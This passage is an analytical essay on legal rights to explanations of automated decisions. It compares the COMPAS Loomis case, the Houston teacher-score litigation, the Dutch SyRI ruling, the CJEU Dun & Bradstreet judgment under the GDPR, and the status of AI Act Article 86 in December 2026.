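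The company behind COMPAS would not reveal how the tool turns a person's answers and record into a score. Loomis argued that this secrecy prevented him from challenging the tool's scientific validity and so denied him due process. The court disagreed, reasoning that he could check his own answers and the public records used in the score, and that this was enough if judges used the score properly.

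*SCOW upholds use of COMPAS at sentencing* (Wisconsin State Public Defender, 2016) quotes the opinion's limits on proper use of the score. A judge may not use the score to decide whether to imprison someone or for how long. The judge must also explain other factors that "independently support the sentence imposed". Any report that contains a score must carry a written warning that, among other things, the method is proprietary and nobody has validated it on people in Wisconsin.

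Loomis's sentence stood. The trial judge had said he would have imposed the same sentence without the score, but nobody could check that by reading his reasons. Once a judge has seen the words "high risk", the offender's record may look worse, and the judge can then cite the record as an independent factor. The score may therefore have added a year to the sentence even if the stated reasons are sound. A researcher could test for this effect by giving many judges the same file with and without the score, but a defendant can't do that on appeal.

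The warning has a similar weakness. Judges learn from it that the score may be unreliable, but it gives them no way to check whether the score in their case is wrong.

Houston's school district used a private company's statistical model to estimate how much each teacher had raised pupils' test results, and it could dismiss teachers with low scores. The company kept its software and method secret, so teachers could not recalculate their own scores. In *Houston Federation of Teachers v. Houston Independent School District* (2017), a federal court in Texas noted that a score could be wrong because of anything from a data-entry mistake to a fault in the code. Correcting one teacher's score could also change every other teacher's, and the district did not readily recalculate scores.

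The court allowed the teachers' due process claim to go to trial because they had no meaningful way to verify scores that could lead to their dismissal. It did not find that any score was wrong, and it rejected the argument that the scores were too irrational to use at all. It added that the company could keep its trade secrets, but that if secrecy made a fair procedure impossible, the remedy would be to stop the district from using the scores in dismissal decisions. The district settled later that year and agreed not to dismiss teachers based on scores they can't verify.

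The Houston and Wisconsin cases differ partly in the role the score played. Someone who loses a job because of a score has nothing else to contest, whereas the Wisconsin court could point to the judge's other reasons. The courts also differed in what they counted as checking. In Wisconsin, Loomis could check the inputs to his score, but the Houston court thought teachers also needed to be able to check the calculation. Faulty code can produce a wrong score even when the inputs are correct.

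The Dutch case concerned SyRI, a system that combined records from different government bodies to flag people who might be committing benefit or tax fraud. The government did not disclose the risk model or its indicators, and officials had no general duty to tell people that the system had processed their data. In 2020, the District Court of The Hague held that the law behind SyRI violated the right to private life, because the system was not transparent or verifiable enough to justify the intrusion.

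The government described SyRI as a fairly simple comparison of data, while its opponents feared something closer to large-scale machine learning. The judges could not tell who was right, because the government had not shown them the model either. Their ruling left the law without legal effect, and the government did not appeal. This protected everyone SyRI might have flagged, including people who would never have known they had anything to contest.

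### The phone contract

European Union law now gives individuals some rights of their own. An Austrian mobile phone company turned down a customer because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet rated her credit standing too low. SCL's *CJEU rules that data subjects are entitled to explanations* (2025) reports that the contract would have cost €10 a month.

She relied on the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law. It entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" when a decision with serious effects is fully automated. Where the GDPR allows such a decision, they can normally also ask for a human to review it, give their view and contest the result. Lawyers had argued for years about whether these rights include an explanation of one's own case, because the clearest wording appears only in the regulation's preamble.

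In February 2025, the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled in the customer's favour. Its press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), states that the explanation must enable the person "to understand and challenge the automated decision". The company has to describe the procedure and principles it actually applied, so that she can understand which of her data it used and how. Handing over the algorithm would not be enough, because most people couldn't use a complicated formula. The court suggested it might help to tell her how far different data would have changed the result.

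That suggestion is good because it produces a testable statement. If the company writes that she would have passed with two more years at the same address, a regulator can change that one entry, run the program again and check whether she passes. Researchers did much the same when they tested neural networks on an invented pension benefit. A general remark that the program considers "address history and payment behaviour" can't fail such a test, so she learns very little from it.

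Companies can't defeat the right just by citing trade secrets. As Data Protection Hub's *CJEU, judgment of 27 February 2025, C-203/22, Dun & Bradstreet Austria* explains, the dispute can then go to closed proceedings, where an independent authority or court sees the information and decides how much of it the customer may have. The Wisconsin court, by contrast, let the company keep its secret and added a warning.

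The words "actually applied" come close to requiring a faithful explanation, which is more than appeal courts ask of judges. A credit company that invented a respectable reason after the fact would not be describing the principles it applied. But the ruling doesn't require the reason to be good. A customer may learn that the program marked her down because she had moved house, but she would need some other rule forbidding this to challenge the decision.

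In a related complaint about credit scoring, *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence In Law* (2026) argues that the law should ask for justifiable AI and that explanations centred on the algorithm ignore the social setting of the decision. The objection is fair for a customer who wants the contract. But she can't easily attack a justification as a pretext unless she also knows what the program did, so demands for justifications and explanations work better together.

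The GDPR's rule on automated decisions covers only those based *solely* on automated processing, which leaves a large gap for legal uses. In a 2023 case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the court narrowed the gap by treating the score itself as an automated decision where somebody else "draws strongly" on it, as Arthur Cox's *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects* reports. If an official reads a prediction, studies the file and then decides, that decision would probably still fall outside the rule.

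### Article 86 in December 2026

The AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, covers decisions that a person makes with a program's help. Article 86 applies when someone takes a decision "on the basis of the output" of a high-risk system and the decision has legal or similarly significant effects. A person who considers that the decision harms their health, safety or fundamental rights can then demand "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role and the main elements of the decision (AI Act Service Desk, official text of *Article 86*).

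Annex III lists the high-risk uses, which include credit scoring, hiring, access to public benefits, and systems that help courts research and interpret facts and law. Article 86 therefore seems to cover a judge who uses an outcome predictor.

It is unclear whether anyone can use this right yet. A consumer manual from Austria's social affairs ministry (Sozialministerium, 2025) gives the starting date as 2 August 2026. That was correct at the time, and it is still the general date on which the AI Act applies, but the EU amended the act in July 2026 because the technical standards for high-risk systems were late.

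The amendment, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), postpones until 2 December 2027 the part of the act that classifies the uses in Annex III as high-risk, along with the main duties for such systems. It does not postpone Article 86, so in December 2026 the right to an explanation is formally in force, but the rule that determines which systems it covers is not. A claimant could argue that Article 86 refers to Annex III directly and doesn't need the classification rule.

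The amended transitional rules would be another obstacle for her. The act applies to high-risk systems on the market before the postponed date in December 2027 only if their design changes significantly from that date on. Every system in use in December 2026 was on the market before then, so the rule, read literally, leaves almost nobody with an enforceable claim under Article 86 this year. The rules differ for public authorities' systems, but their providers and users have until 2 August 2030 to comply.

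The phone customer's rights do not depend on any of these dates, because they come from the GDPR, which has applied since 2018. The 2025 ruling also interprets the GDPR. Article 86 applies only where other EU law does not already provide the same right.

The American and European rules ask for quite different things:

| | How the system works | Reasons for this result | Means to contest it |
|---|---|---|---|
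| *Loomis* | Stays secret, with a written warning | The judge must give independent reasons for the sentence | Checking the inputs, and an ordinary appeal |
| Houston | May stay secret if the scores don't cost teachers their jobs | Not the main issue | A meaningful way to verify the score |
| SyRI | Enough disclosure to verify the system | Not the main issue | People must be able to learn that it affects them |
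| GDPR after the 2025 ruling | Procedure and principles, not the formula | Which personal data the company used, and how | Human review and a right to contest |
| Article 86 | The system's role in the decision | The main elements of the decision | None in the article itself |

Article 86 is weakest in the last column. BEUC's *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), a position paper from the European consumer organisation, argues that explanations must enable people to challenge decisions effectively, but Article 86 doesn't state this requirement. A bank could perhaps comply with its wording by telling an applicant that a program supplied a score, a member of staff took it into account, and the main elements were income and existing debts. The applicant could not tell from this whether the program used the correct figure for her income.

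The phrase "main elements" also leaves open whose reasons the person gets. If a judge receives a prediction and then writes her own judgment, the judgment already contains the main elements of her decision. Article 86 would add a statement of the program's role, but the judge, like Loomis's judge, may be wrong even if she sincerely believes that the prediction made no difference.

There is no evidence that any of these rules helps people catch more mistakes. Prajescu and Confalonieri (2025), in *Argumentation-Based Explainability for Legal AI*, argue that programs built around arguments and counterarguments fit EU law best, because the person affected can dispute a particular argument. The experiments on debate and on how much effort checking takes give that view some indirect support. Prajescu and Confalonieri list testing in real courts as an open challenge.

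Even an excellent explanation would not reveal some errors. Prajescu and Confalonieri describe a Dutch scandal, separate from SyRI, in which the tax authorities used an algorithm to look for childcare benefit fraud. It was twice as likely to flag people with dual nationality, and families falsely accused of fraud had to pay money back. Suppose one of those families had received an accurate letter explaining that a low income and a missing form had raised its score. The family could have sent in the form, but it could not have learned from the letter that similar families with only a Dutch passport were passing the same check, because that comparison requires other people's results.
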